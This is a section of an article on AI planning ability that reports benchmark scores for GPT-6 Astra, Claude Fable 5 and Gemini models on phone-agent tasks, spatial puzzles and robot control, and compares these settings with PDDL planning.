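
### GPT-6 and Claude Fable

Scores on newly generated PDDL problems do not seem to be public yet for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude Fable models. Researchers have tested some of these models on other kinds of planning, where a wrong answer can come from misreading an image or misusing a tool as well as from a bad plan.

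On *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that plan tasks on a phone, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9 percent, Claude Fable 5 scored 74.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.2. The score combines the use of tools, memory, stored skills and helper agents, so it only partly measures planning.

The differences are much larger on *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about knots, enclosures and other spatial relations. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.8 percent of the planning puzzles, against 4.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the competition planners. Gemini answered only 19 percent of the simpler reasoning questions correctly, so it probably misunderstood many of the puzzles before it had to plan anything. GPT-6 Astra solved 81.9 percent of the easy planning puzzles and 17.7 percent of the hard ones. People solved nearly all of the easy ones.

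GPT-6 Astra can also control robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it on 12 benchmarks. Before the tests, the model could study example runs, where available, and write notes for itself. It matched or beat the best published result on most of the benchmarks. The notes helped most when the new task closely resembled the examples, much as fine-tuned planners do best in familiar domains. On one set of robot-arm tasks, its success rate roughly tripled to 81.9 percent when it was allowed ten times as many steps, because it often detected a failed action and tried again.

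It scored lowest on household jobs and navigation tasks with many stages, where it lost track of what it had done and what remained. It also had trouble telling whether an action had worked, and could not reliably recover from irreversible mistakes. A PDDL problem is easier in these respects because it specifies every effect exactly, and a model can revise its plan any number of times before any action is carried out.
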